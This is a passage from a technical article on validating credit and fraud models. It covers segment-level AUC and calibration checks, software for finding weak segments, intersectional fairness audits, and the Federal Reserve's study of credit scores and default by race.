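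Kallus and Zhou show why within-group AUCs aren't enough. On data about reoffending by American defendants, their model had a slightly higher AUC among Black defendants (0.737) than among white ones (0.701). But it ranked a Black defendant who did not reoffend as safer than a white defendant who committed a violent offence in only 60% of pairs, compared with 81% when the races were reversed.

Their credit example is less clear. In a German set of 1,000 loan applicants, the model ranked good payers under 25 as safer than older defaulters in 70.8% of pairs, and older good payers as safer than young defaulters in 80.2%. The standard errors are 4.8 and 3.1 percentage points, so the gap is about 1.6 times its standard error and could be due to chance. Kallus and Zhou then shifted one age group's scores, which changes the ranking between groups but not within them. The two figures moved to 75.3%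 and 76.0%, and the overall AUC fell from 0.798 to 0.779.

### A correct model can have a cross-segment AUC of zero

A low cross-segment AUC can occur even when every forecast is right, although Sudjianto and Liu treat it as a possible sign of miscalibration or bias. The four invented groups of 1,000 borrowers again serve as an example. Their true and forecast default rates are 1%, 2%, 8% and 16%, and the first two groups form the safer half.

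| Invented figures | 1,970 good payers, safer half | 1,760 good payers, riskier half |
|---|---|---|
| 30 defaulters, safer half | weight 0.059, AUC 0.585 | weight 0.052, AUC 0 |
| 240 defaulters, riskier half | weight 0.469, AUC 1 | weight 0.419, AUC 0.595 |

The four products add up to 0.753, the overall AUC. The zero occurs because everybody in the safer half really is less likely to default than anybody in the riskier half, but a few of them default anyway. Refitting the model to the same data would not change it. The good payers in the riskier half would benefit only from new information that distinguished them from the others in that half.

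As with a single segment, the validator compares each AUCᵢⱼ with the AUC that correct forecasts would give and looks for boxes that fall well short of it.

### Thirty thousand card clients

Sudjianto and Liu's first real test uses a public file on 30,000 credit-card clients in Taiwan. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Default of Credit Card Clients* (2016), the file records each client's credit limit, sex, education, marital status and age, along with bills and payments from April to September 2005. The model must predict default in the following month.

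They trained three gradient-boosting programs, which add up small decision trees as CredWise does, on 80% of the clients and tested them on the rest. Each tree could make only one split, so it used only one fact about a client. Models built this way are easy to explain, but they can't learn that a large bill matters more for a client who has already missed payments.

| Model | AUC, training clients | AUC, test clients | Brier score, test clients | Log loss, test clients |
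|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.776 | 0.774 | 0.1328 | 0.4274 |
| XGBoost | 0.784 | 0.779 | 0.1320 | 0.4237 |
| CatBoost | 0.785 | 0.780 | 0.1319 | 0.4234 |

Sudjianto and Liu then used a validation program, MoDeVa, to group similar clients into clusters. Many clusters had fairly high AUCs, but a few were near or below 0.6, and they concluded that the models rank those clients poorly.

Chance alone would not explain such a drop in a cluster of reasonable size. With 600 test clients, including 130 defaulters, a measured AUC of 0.60 has a margin of error of about ±0.06, so it is still well below 0.78. A more serious difficulty is that clustering puts similar clients together, so the AUC may fall for the same reason as in a narrow score band. If the weakness is real, the nearly equal training and test results suggest that the models are too simple, and deeper trees would be the obvious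 thing to try.

### What 0.120 and 0.651 mean

The second test uses 200,000 computer-generated card transactions, of which 1.83% are fraudulent and count as positives. Sudjianto and Liu trained CatBoost on the earliest 80%, using 14 variables such as the time since the customer's last transaction and the merchant's past fraud rate. On the remaining 20%, the model had an AUC of 0.771, which they divide into 0.120 from pairs within clusters and 0.651 from pairs between clusters.

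It is tempting to read this as poor ranking within clusters and good ranking between them. But each part is a sum of AUCs already multiplied by their weights, and a small part may simply contain few pairs. Sudjianto and Liu do not give the total weight of the within-cluster pairs, and the average AUCs depend heavily on it:

| Assumed share of pairs within clusters | Average AUC within | Average AUC between |
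|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 17% | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| 24% | 0.50 | 0.86 |

At 15% the model ranks slightly better inside clusters than across them, and at 24% it does no better than guessing inside them. The share shrinks as the validator uses more segments. If ten segments had equal sizes and equal default rates, only one pair in ten would fall inside a segment, however good the model was.

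AUC within clusters ranged from below 0.60, in three clusters, to about 0.80 or higher. Two clusters contained no fraud, so they have no AUC of their own, but their legitimate transactions still form pairs with frauds in other clusters.

### Scores that do add up

The Brier score is simpler to split than the AUC. Each loan has its own squared error, so the overall score is the average of the segment scores, weighted by the number of loans in each. Log loss splits the same way. It is the average of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. A defaulter given a 1% chance of default adds 4.6 to the log loss total and one given a 50% chance adds 0.69, while their squared errors are 0.98 and 0.25.

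Sudjianto and Liu used a cluster's Brier score to measure calibration. One fraud cluster had a respectable AUC but the second-highest Brier score, which they took as evidence of overconfident forecasts. Another had the second-lowest AUC and the second-lowest Brier score, and they called the model well calibrated there.

That inference is unsafe, because the Brier score depends strongly on how common the outcome is. Hoessly (2025) shows in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* that if a borrower's true risk is *q* and the model forecasts exactly *q*, the expected score is *q* − *q*². That is 0.09 at a 10% risk and 0.16 at 20%, so the riskier segment scores 0.07 worse even when both forecasts are perfect. Forecasting 20% for borrowers whose risk is 10% adds only 0.01. A badly calibrated segment with few defaults can easily have a better Brier score than a perfectly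 calibrated one with many.

A constant forecast of the average default rate, *y*, is therefore a more useful baseline, as it was for CredWise. It scores *y* − *y*². In the Taiwan data, 22.12% of clients defaulted, according to *findr* (2026), a paper on fair credit scoring that uses the same file. That puts the baseline at about 0.172, so the three models' 0.132 is a clear improvement. Hoessly warns that even a perfect model scores close to the baseline when everybody's true risk is similar.

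### Why the fraud model scores worse than a constant

On the fraud data, forecasting 1.83% for every transaction would give a Brier score of about 0.018. The CatBoost model scored 0.203, eleven times worse. Its log loss was 0.568, against 0.091 for the constant forecast.

The likely cause is class weighting, which also pushed CredWise's raw forecasts too high. Sudjianto and Liu made each fraud count as much in training as about 54 legitimate transactions. *Odds-Shift Slippage in One-vs-Rest Rankers* (Goto, 2026) restates an older result that a weight of *w* moves the ideal forecast from *p* to *wp*/(*wp* + 1 − *p*). With a weight of 54, a true risk of 1.83% becomes a forecast of about 50%. Forecasting 50% for every transaction would give a Brier score of 0.25, and the model's 0.203 is what one might expect from forecasts spread around that level. Overfitting can't explain the score, because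 the model's Brier score on its training data was 0.202.

Other evidence on rebalancing is mixed. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) balanced the two outcomes in ten medical datasets by copying, inventing or dropping cases. This raised Brier scores by 0.029 to 0.080 and did not improve the AUC. But in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, a different Liu (2026) found that class weighting barely changed the calibration error of tree models, from 0.052 to 0.058 on average. Goto also found boosted models that deviated widely from the formula. The trees in the *Hidden Cost* tests had no depth limit, and very deep trees can isolate training cases with the same outcome in their own branches, where the weight makes no difference. The fraud model fitted its training data loosely, so the weight probably had more effect.

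According to XGBoost's *Notes on Parameter Tuning*, rebalancing suits a developer who cares only about the AUC, but not one who needs the right probabilities. Applying the same correction to all the forecasts, as in CredWise, would leave every AUCᵢⱼ unchanged, so the split into 0.120 and 0.651 holds despite the miscalibration.

If the formula holds, the cluster readings are unreliable. A cluster with 0.5% fraud would get forecasts of about 21% and a Brier score near 0.05, while a cluster with 5% fraud would get forecasts of about 74% and a score near 0.52. The first cluster would look well calibrated beside the second, even though its forecasts would be more than 40 times too high. Sudjianto and Liu do report that their worst clusters had higher fraud rates than the rest.

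### An AUC for each borrower's neighbourhood

All these calculations need segments with fixed borders. Ren, Győrffy-Kerekes and colleagues (2026), in *Local Discrimination of Binary Classifiers via Localized AUC Functional*, avoid fixed borders by calculating a local AUC around each person. It weights every pair in the data by the product of both members' similarity to that person. Similarity is (1 − *d*)¹⁵, where *d* is the average difference over all recorded characteristics, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who differs by 10% on average has a similarity of 0.21, and someone who differs by 20% has 0.04. A second model then learns which characteristics go with a low local AUC.

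Ren and colleagues applied this to a widely used American model of heart risk. They used US survey data to find the regions where the model was weak, then checked those regions on 355,122 people in the UK Biobank, a large health study. The model's AUC was 0.71 in the half where they expected it to be weak and 0.76 in the other half.

Ren and colleagues also ran a simulation with a model identical to the process that had generated the data, so it could not be wrong. Their method still found a weak half with an AUC of 0.69 and a strong half with 0.88. The weak half consisted of people in the middle of the risk range, where the two outcomes overlap most. Ren and colleagues therefore check how widely the forecasts vary in a weak region and whether its AUC is below the level the forecasts imply. A region with varied forecasts and a clear shortfall needs a better model. If the forecasts are nearly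 identical and there is no shortfall, refitting won't help.

The paper tests the method only on simulated and medical data, but a bank could apply it to loans without changing the formula. The claim that it finds weak regions "without loss of power" is too strong for a single neighbourhood, because the weights fall so quickly with distance that a local AUC may depend on only a few similar defaulters. It is then about as uncertain as the AUC of a small segment.

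## Software that searches for weak segments: PiML and Slice Finder

A validator who picks segments by hand usually checks one feature at a time, such as region, loan type or loan-to-value. This misses a model that fails only where two features combine. Suppose a bank has 25,000 borrowers who live on commission, with a forecast default rate of 3%, and 20,000 loans with high loan-to-value ratios, with a forecast of 4%. The forecasts are accurate except for the 1,000 loans that belong to both groups, where the model forecasts 4% and 8% default. That is 40 more defaults than forecast. The excess is 6.5 standard deviations in the combined segment but only about 1.5 among all the commission earners or all the high-ratio loans, so both single-feature checks pass.

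The number of combinations soon becomes too large to check by hand. Cutting each of CredWise's 18 facts into 10 bins gives these totals:

| Features combined | Segments | Average loans per segment in a book of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 180 | 5,000 |
| Two | 15,300 | 500 |
| Three | 816,000 | 50 |

Software can work through the one- and two-feature segments quickly. The drawback, shown in the last column, is that each segment holds fewer loans, so its results are noisier.

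### PiML's WeakSpot test

PiML is a free Python toolbox for building and checking models. *PiML Toolbox for Interpretable Machine Learning Model Development and Validation* (Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes its design. All five authors worked on model risk at Wells Fargo. They launched PiML in May 2022, and a year later several banks had adopted it.

PiML's user guide, *WeakSpot*, describes a test in which the validator chooses one or two features. The program cuts them into bins, measures the model's performance in each, and flags bins that hold enough loans and perform worse than the model overall by a set ratio. By default it uses 10 bins of equal width, a ratio of 1.1 and a minimum of 20 loans. If the overall AUC is 0.80, it flags bins with an AUC below 0.80 / 1.1, or 0.727. For measures where lower is better, such as the Brier score, it multiplies the overall figure by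 1.1 and flags bins above the result. It also merges neighbouring weak bins.

Equal-width bins work poorly for some features, such as income, because most borrowers would fall into the first bin or two and a handful of very high earners would fill the rest. The program can instead calculate the error on each loan, fit a small decision tree that separates loans with large errors from loans with small ones, and use the tree's splits as bin boundaries. This method works only for measures that average over single loans, so it excludes the AUC, which depends on pairs of loans.

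The guide demonstrates the test on the Taiwan credit-card client data. The model's test accuracy is about 0.82, so the floor is about 0.75. Cutting one repayment variable into bins produces one weak region, and adding a second produces five.

These regions may not be faults in the model. If everyone in a group has a 35% chance of default, even a perfect model can classify only 65% of them correctly. If everyone in a group has the same risk, and it lies between 25% and 75%, accuracy falls below the 0.75 floor however good the forecasts are. Clients with poor repayment records are the most likely to be in that range. Calibration is a safer measure for the search, as it was for narrow score bands.

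### A search on simulated credit data

PiML also includes a simulated credit file. In PiML's *Segmented Diagnose (Classification)*, a worked example, the model predicts whether an application was approved, so the errors concern approvals and not defaults. The program cuts each feature separately and ranks the segments by accuracy. The sizes and accuracies it prints imply an overall accuracy of 68.1% on 4,000 test applications. These are the four worst segments, with feature values on a rescaled range:

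| Segment | Applications | Accuracy | Standard deviations below 68.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance 0.183–0.209 | 63 | 54.0% | 2.4 |
| Mortgage 0.045–0.064 | 487 | 59.8% | 3.9 |
| Mortgage 0.072–0.076 | 87 | 59.8% | 1.7 |
| Balance below 0.011 | 575 | 60.3% | 4.0 |

The segment of 63 applications ranks first, but the evidence is much stronger for the two large segments. Small segments tend to rank high because their accuracy varies most by chance.

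The segments WeakSpot flags depend on its settings. Its default rule sets the floor at 61.9% for these results and flags all four segments. Raising the minimum size to 100 leaves only the two large ones. Raising the ratio to 1.2 instead leaves only the segment of size 63. Lowering the ratio to 1.05 flags at least ten segments.

WeakSpot searches the training data unless the validator changes the setting. Such a search can find places where the model is too simple, but it tends to miss overfitting. In the segment of 63, the model's accuracy was 75.6% on the training applications and 54.0% on the test ones, and its AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.58. On the training data, the default rule would have flagged this segment only if the model's overall training accuracy exceeded 83%.

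PiML's *Segmented*, another page of the guide, recommends comparing a weak segment with the rest of the data, feature by feature, to find out why the model does worse there.

Solytics Partners' *Unlock Speed, Scale, and Depth in AI/ML Analytics* describes MoDeVa, which Sudjianto and Liu used for their clusters, as PiML's successor. Solytics sells risk software and employs Sudjianto as an adviser. Unlike PiML, MoDeVa is proprietary, though it has a free tier for developers. ValidMind, another validation product, has a similar test that compares performance in each bin with a fixed minimum instead of the model's average. Its documentation, *WeakspotsDiagnosis*, states that the choice of bins can be arbitrary and that no threshold suits every model.

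### Slice Finder and the control of false findings

WeakSpot's only check against chance results is its minimum segment size. Slice Finder, an older program, includes a statistical test for them. Chung, Kraska and colleagues introduced it in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) and developed part of it at Google. It looks for large segments that a person can describe in a few conditions, such as "married" or "married and aged 30 to 40", and on which the model performs clearly worse than on the rest of the data.

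The program calculates the log loss on every case. Let *L*ₛ be the average loss in the segment and *L*ᵣ the average in the rest of the data, with variances *V*ₛ and *V*ᵣ and numbers of cases *n*ₛ and *n*ᵣ. The effect size is

φ = √2 × (*L*ₛ − *L*ᵣ) / √(*V*ₛ + *V*ᵣ).

An effect size of 1 means that the two averages are one standard deviation apart. By the usual convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Whether the gap could be luck is a separate matter, for which the program uses Welch's t-test:

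*t* = (*L*ₛ − *L*ᵣ) / √(*V*ₛ/*n*ₛ + *V*ᵣ/*n*ᵣ).

Suppose a segment of 400 loans has an average loss of 0.45 and a variance of 0.6, while the other 9,600 loans have an average loss of 0.30 and a variance of 0.4. The effect size is 0.21 and *t* is 3.8, so the gap is small but unlikely to be due to chance. If the segment had only 40 loans, the effect size would be the same but *t* would be 1.2, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

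The search begins with segments defined by one condition. If a segment passes both tests, the program reports it and does not divide it further. Otherwise, it adds a second condition, then a third, until it has found as many segments as the user asked for. This favours large segments with short descriptions.

The search also has to correct for running many tests. The Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg corrections require the number of tests in advance, which is unknown in an open-ended search. Slice Finder instead uses alpha-investing, which starts with a budget equal to the tolerated error rate, draws on it for each test, and adds to it after each significant finding. The program uses the whole budget every time, on the assumption that the large segments it tests first are the most likely to be truly weak. This method aims to keep the expected number of false findings to a set fraction, such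 as 5%, of the expected number of all findings.

This protection is incomplete because the program draws on its budget only for segments that have already passed the effect-size test on the same data. The program also examines the many segments that fail that test, but they don't reduce the budget. When a segment is much smaller than the rest and its losses vary about as much, *t* is roughly φ × √*n*ₛ. Chung and colleagues required an effect size of 0.4 in their main experiments, and at that level any such segment with 17 or more cases would automatically pass an uncorrected 5% test.

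Chung and colleagues tried the program on census records of 30,000 Americans, using a model that predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000. The log loss was 0.35 overall, 0.41 for men and 0.22 for women. The largest weak segment was married people, with 14,065 members and an effect size of 0.58. In these records, married people are far more likely than others to earn above $50,000, so their outcomes are harder to predict, and part of the gap would remain even with a perfect model. Log loss therefore has the same weakness here as accuracy does in WeakSpot.

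They also planted weak segments by randomly changing the recorded outcomes in parts of the census data, then checked whether the program found them. Its step-by-step search located them better than a decision tree, because a tree cannot report overlapping segments, and clustering did worst. In the card fraud data, which had 984 transactions, the top segments held 27 to 98 each, and the anonymised features made them hard to interpret.

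Many later programs omit the significance test. *Model Slicing for Responsible AI* (Godfrey, Golab and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve segment-search methods and gives a condition for statistical significance only for Slice Finder. Several others simply return the worst few segments.

*FreaAI* (Ackerman, Raz and Zalmanovici, 2021), built by IBM researchers, tests for significance but does not correct for the number of tests. It fits decision trees to a model's errors on one, two or three features at a time. For each weak segment, it calculates how often a random draw of the same size would contain so few correct forecasts. In the German credit file, one segment had 14 correct forecasts out of 21 when about 16 were expected. That happens by luck 19% of the time, so the program discards the segment.

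The model got about 70 of the 300 test loans wrong. Using those errors, the tree search on one and two features produced 639 candidate segments and reported 185 as significant at the 5% level and 90 at the 1% level. If the 639 had been an ordinary sample of segments from a sound model, about 32 would have passed at the 5% level. But the search chose them because they looked bad, so many more would pass by chance, and this output doesn't show how many of the 185 are real. Ackerman and colleagues leave correcting for this to later work and call their test an initial sanity check.

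### Confirming a finding on fresh data

Suppose a model is 80% accurate everywhere, so it has no weak segments. WeakSpot's default rule would still flag any bin whose measured accuracy fell below 72.7%. By chance alone, this would happen to 20% of bins with 20 loans, 3.4% of bins with 100, and fewer than 1 in 10,000 bins with 500. A two-feature search covering 1,000 bins of 100 loans each would flag about 34 of them, and the worst would have an accuracy of about 67%, which would look alarming if reported alone.

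The remedy is to search one set of loans and test the findings on another. The validator might search half the test loans, write down the 20 worst segments with their exact boundaries, and test only those on the other half. A Bonferroni correction then divides the 5% significance level by 20 instead of by thousands, which makes real problems much easier to detect. On the second half, the bin that showed 67% will on average return to 80%. A segment with a real weakness will usually look less bad there too, so the validator should estimate the size of the weakness from the second half. Loans from a later year are a harder test than a random half, because a downturn in one region could affect both halves of the same year.

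Splitting the data leaves a small lender with few loans in each part. Half of the German test set is 150 loans with about 35 errors, too few to confirm anything but a very large gap.

### Groups the search cannot see

A search over the model's inputs can't find a segment defined by something the model doesn't use. In the simulated credit example, the analyst removed race and gender before training, and the program looked for weak segments only among the remaining features. It could flag applicants with certain balances, but it couldn't flag the women among them as a separate segment. PiML has a separate fairness test, which needs data on race or gender that the analyst has to add to the test data. Lenders often lack data on race.

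The choice of error measure can also hide a disadvantaged group. Godfrey and colleagues give an invented example of 16 loan applicants. The model classifies all seven women correctly but only six of the nine men, so a search based on accuracy would flag only the men. Yet the rejected women would need an average of 45 more in income to be approved, compared with 25 for the rejected men.

### Equal by race, equal by sex, unequal together

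Even with data on the traits, checking them one at a time can fail in the same way as checking region and loan type one at a time. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) named the problem after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to favour a party. In this invented example, each of four groups has 1,000 borrowers who would repay.

| Wrongly flagged good payers (invented) | Men | Women | Both sexes |
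|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 300 (30%) | 100 (10%) | 400 (20%) |
| White | 100 (10%) | 300 (30%) | 400 (20%) |
| Both races | 400 (20%) | 400 (20%) | 800 (20%) |

The false-alarm rate is 20% for each race and for each sex. A lender that reported only these rates would show no gap, even though the model wrongly flags Black men and white women three times as often as it does Black women and white men.

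Gaps between groups defined by several traits can arise without anyone intending them. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) summarises later experiments in which common methods for making models fairer often equalised results on single traits but left large gaps for combinations of traits.

Checking every combination of traits quickly becomes impractical, since ten yes-or-no traits make 1,024 combinations and traits measured on a scale, such as age, make far more. A lender also cannot promise equal error rates for every conceivable group. As Kearns and colleagues observe, any imperfect model is unfair to the group made up of the people it got wrong. They therefore limit the search to groups that a simple rule on the protected traits can describe.

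They also showed that finding the worst such group is the same kind of problem as training a model. To look for unequal false alarms, the auditor trains a second model on the good payers to predict, from protected traits alone, which of them the first model flagged. If the second model succeeds, its rule describes a group with an unusual false-alarm rate. No fast method is guaranteed to find the worst group in every case, but ordinary training methods often work well.

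Their measure multiplies a group's gap by the share of the whole population made up of that group's good payers. A 10-point gap scores 0.025 if the group's good payers are 25% of the population, but a 50-point gap scores only 0.005 if they are 1%. This weighting keeps the audit from flagging random variation in tiny groups, but it also lets severe harm to a small group go unflagged.

To correct the gaps, Kearns and colleagues alternate two programs. One trains the model, the other finds the group it treats worst, and the first then retrains the model with a penalty for unfairness to that group. They tested this by predicting which of 1,994 American communities had high violent crime, using 18 traits that mostly concerned race. With little constraint on unfairness, the model's error rate was about 12%, and the measured unfairness to its worst group was 0.025. Removing the measured unfairness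 entirely raised the error rate to about 21%, compared with 30% for labeling every community low-crime. These results come from the training data, so results on new communities could be worse.

### Multicalibration

At about the same time, Hébert-Johnson and co-authors proposed a related standard, multicalibration, for models that forecast probabilities. It requires the forecasts to be calibrated within every group in a large collection of overlapping groups, such as women, borrowers over 60, and women over 60.

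In its simplest form, the method repeatedly searches for a group and a forecast level where the forecast and the observed default rate disagree, then corrects those forecasts. For example, if 6% of women over 60 with a forecast of 10% defaulted, the program lowers their forecasts by four points and searches again. The correction may worsen the calibration of another group, such as all women, which a later round then corrects. Each correction lowers the Brier score on the data in use, and the score can't fall below zero, so the process must end. The corrections can still fit noise, so the validator needs to check them on fresh loans.

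*Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) includes a test of a small neural network on a credit-default dataset. Multicalibration reduced the calibration error across groups from 0.058 to 0.009. Platt scaling, a much older method that fits one S-shaped curve to all the forecasts and ignores groups, reduced it to 0.006. The difference between the two results is within their margins of variation, and accuracy stayed at 81.9% throughout. Most of the original error therefore probably affected all groups alike. A bank should try a single correction for all groups first, then check whether any group still has a gap that a fresh sample confirms.

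Multicalibration does not equalise false-alarm rates across groups. If one group defaults more often, correct forecasts will put a larger share of its good payers above the risk cut-off.

### AI agents as validators

In *Agentic AI Systems Applied to Tasks in Financial Services*, Okpala, Golgoon and Kannan (2025), who worked at the American card company Discover Financial Services, gave parts of a validator's job to AI agents, programs built on language models that can write and run code. Separate agents checked the model's documents, rebuilt the model, reviewed its design and tested it on altered data. On a public file of 32,581 loans, the model's accuracy fell from 93.4% to 79.1% when an agent replaced numeric inputs with random values. That is barely better than the 78% the model would score by predicting the more common outcome for every loan. Real applicants, however, would never change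 so abruptly.

A human expert directed every step, and the researchers checked all the output. Newer language models far surpass the ones the agents used. The reported tests covered the whole file and did not split errors by segment, so the experiment provides no evidence on whether agents can find weak segments or tell real weaknesses from chance variation.

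## Default rates and error rates by race: the Federal Reserve's credit-score data

A lender can check whether a model's errors differ by race only if it knows its borrowers' race. US lenders generally may not ask for it except on mortgage applications, and credit bureaus don't record it. In 2003, amid concern that credit scoring might be shutting minorities out of loans, Congress ordered the Federal Reserve to study how scores relate to losses in different groups and whether anything in the models disadvantages protected groups. For the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), staff linked a national sample of credit records to people's race for the first time. Researchers were still using the published score tables in 2026.

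### Matching race to credit records

The credit bureau TransUnion supplied the records of 301,536 people as of June 30, 2003, and again as of December 31, 2004. The second set shows who fell behind on payments in the 18 months between.

To add race to the credit records, TransUnion sent names and Social Security numbers to the Social Security Administration. The agency removed the names and passed each person's race, sex and birth date to the Federal Reserve. The agency never saw the payment histories, and TransUnion never saw anybody's race. The match worked for almost 80% of the sample and 90% of the people with a credit score.

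The Hispanic and Asian figures are less reliable than the white and Black ones. About 40% of the matched people had given their race before 1981, when the form offered only "white", "black" or "other". The Federal Reserve used a statistical model to estimate which of them would have chosen Hispanic, Asian or Native American on the later form, but the model never moved anyone between white and Black.

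The study covered two commercial scores, TransUnion's TransRisk and an early VantageScore, and a model the staff built from 19 facts in the credit records. They converted each score to a rank from 0 to 100, so a score of 50 is the middle of the population. About 20% of the sample had neither commercial score, mostly because they had too few active accounts, so the findings leave out many people with thin files.

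The study also used five definitions of default. The broadest counts anyone who fell 90 days behind on any account, or who acquired a debt-collection account or an adverse public record, and 28% of people met it. The narrowest covers only accounts opened in the first six months and leaves out debts, such as medical debts, that often reach the file only when unpaid. By that definition, 3.4% of accounts defaulted. The other three are based on new accounts, existing accounts, and the share of a person's accounts that went bad.

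### Scores by race, age and neighbourhood

These are the TransRisk results, in ranks, for the 232,467 people who had all three scores:

| Group | People | Average score | Share in the lowest three tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 8,820 | 54.8 | 19.6% |
| White | 148,568 | 54.0 | 25.0% |
| Hispanic | 16,950 | 38.2 | 45.0% |
| Black | 21,368 | 25.6 | 68.2% |
| Under 30 | 33,011 | 34.3 | 46.3% |
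| 62 or older | 44,075 | 68.1 | 12.1% |
| Low-income neighbourhood | 7,631 | 32.5 | 56.0% |
| High-income neighbourhood | 62,426 | 57.9 | 18.8% |
| Neighbourhood under 10% minority | 95,462 | 55.7 | 22.6% |
| Neighbourhood 80% or more minority | 18,258 | 34.6 | 52.3% |

Men and women scored almost the same. A lender that refused everyone with a score in the lowest 30% would approve 31.8% of Black people and 75.0% of white people, an adverse impact ratio of 0.42. For Hispanic people the ratio would be 0.73.

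Past payment trouble accounts for much of the racial difference. According to the Federal Reserve, 62.6% of Black people had at least one seriously late account, collection or adverse public record on their credit record, compared with 28.6% of white people. Black people were also about twice as likely to have a thin credit file.

The 28.3-point gap between white and Black people's average credit scores fell to 22.8 when the Federal Reserve compared people of the same age, sex and marital status. Allowing for neighbourhood income and an estimate of each person's own income reduced it to 18.7, and allowing for the average score in the neighbourhood reduced it to 13.4. The gap between white and Hispanic averages shrank proportionally more, from 15.7 to 3.9. The gap between the youngest and oldest groups hardly changed.

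The racial differences have persisted. The Financial Health Network, a US nonprofit, found in a 2022 survey that more than a third of Black consumers had subprime scores. The oldest account on file averaged 13 years and 5 months for Black consumers and 18 years and 5 months for white consumers of the same age.

### Who defaulted more often than the score predicted

A gap in average scores between racial groups could accurately reflect different default rates. To check, the Federal Reserve calculated the default rate of everyone at each score, compared it with each group's rate at the same score, and averaged the differences.

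Black borrowers defaulted more often than their scores predicted. By the broadest definition of default, their rate was 65.9%, against a predicted 60.3%, and on new accounts it was 21.7%, against a predicted 18.3%. Single people and people in low-income or mostly minority neighbourhoods also defaulted more often than predicted.

Asian borrowers, married people, the foreign-born and people in higher-income neighbourhoods defaulted less often than predicted, so the score made them look riskier than they were. Recent immigrants defaulted on newly opened accounts at a rate more than a quarter below the prediction. Their US credit records are short and so resemble those of young people, who default more. People under 30 defaulted more often than TransRisk and the staff's own model predicted, but on some measures less often than VantageScore predicted. The Federal Reserve's summary does not list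 Hispanic borrowers among the groups that defaulted more often than predicted or among those that defaulted less often.

In the Federal Reserve's data, Black borrowers defaulted more often than their scores predicted, the opposite of what would happen if the scores were biased against them in the usual sense. The same was true of the 2019 personal loans that Coots and colleagues studied, where the rebuilt model underestimated Black borrowers' risk.

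The study could not fully explain the gap. Comparing people of similar age, sex, marital status and neighbourhood reduced it only from 5.6 to 4.7 percentage points. Black borrowers paid higher interest rates than white borrowers with similar scores, sometimes only slightly, but differences in rates, lenders and loan types explained virtually none of the gap. The credit records contain nothing on wealth or employment. In a separate household survey, Black and Hispanic families had less wealth and more unemployment than white families, even after allowing for age, income and family type. A household without savings is more likely to miss payments after a job loss, so this could account for part of the gap, but the Federal Reserve could not link the survey to the scores. The economy was also fairly strong during the 18 months, and the data, as usual, include no outcomes for loans that lenders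 refused.

Companies that sell credit scores accept this kind of comparison as a test of bias. VantageScore's *Testing Methodologies for Credit Score Models* (2015) calls a score biased if it corresponds to different default risks in different ethnic groups. VantageScore (2022) reports that version 4.0 passed, with no measurable difference in any score band. But the company inferred ethnicity from census data for each person's zip code, which puts some people in the wrong group and can hide differences between groups. When the Federal Reserve replaced recorded race with the racial make-up of the census block, a much smaller area, the Black–white score gap fell from 28.4 points to 15.1.

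### Five ways to set a cut-off

The Federal Reserve had compared the default rates of people with the same score. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) used its tables to examine how often a lender would refuse people who would have repaid. They used the TransRisk scores of Asian, white, Hispanic and Black people and the broadest definition of default.

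Their hypothetical lender breaks even on borrowers with an 18% risk of default, so it loses about 4.6 times (82/18) as much on a defaulted loan as it earns on a repaid one. They chose 18% because it corresponds to a credit score of 620, a common minimum for ordinary loans. The 18% is the risk of defaulting on any account, but the risk on a single new loan at that score is only about 2%.

The lender can follow any of five rules:

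- **Maximum profit:** each group gets the cut-off at which 18% of its members default.
- **One cut-off:** everyone faces the same score.
- **Equal approval**, also called demographic parity: the lender approves the same share of every group.
- **Equal opportunity:** it approves the same share of good payers in every group, so false-alarm rates are equal.
- **Equalized odds:** it equalises both the false-alarm rate and the missed-default rate.

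| Rule | Good payers refused | Defaulters approved | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Black good payers far more often than others | No constraint | 100% |
| One cut-off | Black good payers far more often than others | No constraint | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Equal in all four groups | Minority defaulters more often than white ones | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Equal, slightly more refusals for all four | Equal in all four groups | 80.2% |
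| Equal approval | Black good payers least often | Widest gap between Black and white defaulters | 69.8% |

When every group faces the same cut-off, Asian and white good payers do best. Hispanic good payers probably fall between them and Black good payers, as their scores do. Black borrowers default somewhat more often at the same score, so a profit-maximising lender free to use race would generally set them a higher cut-off. Using a single cut-off instead costs the lender very little, because a given score means nearly the same risk in every group.

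Hardt and colleagues reject equal approval for two reasons. A lender could satisfy it by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and at random in another. It would also rule out a perfect model if the groups default at different rates, because approving exactly the people who repay would produce different approval rates.

Equal opportunity needs only a separate cut-off for each group. Equalized odds is harder to meet, because cut-offs that give two groups the same false-alarm rate usually give them different missed-default rates. The lender therefore needs two cut-offs per group, approving everyone above the upper one, refusing everyone below the lower one, and deciding the rest by lottery. For the groups that the score predicts best, the lottery discards information until the lender's decisions are as poor as those for the group it predicts worst. This is why equalized odds costs almost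 three times as much as equal opportunity.

### Why error rates differ when default rates differ

Unequal error rates can appear even when a flag means the same thing in every group. Let *p* be a group's default rate and PPV (positive predictive value) the share of flagged borrowers who default. Then

false-alarm rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − missed-default rate).

The formula comes from counting borrowers. The share of defaulters a model catches is 1 minus the missed-default rate. PPV then determines how many good payers it flags, and dividing that number by all good payers gives the false-alarm rate. In this invented example, half of the flagged borrowers in each group default (PPV 0.5), and the model misses 40% of the defaulters in each group.

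| Invented figures | Group with 10% default | Group with 30% default |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Defaulters | 100 | 300 |
| Defaulters flagged | 60 | 180 |
| Good payers flagged | 60 | 180 |
| All good payers | 900 | 700 |
| False-alarm rate | 6.7% | 25.7% |

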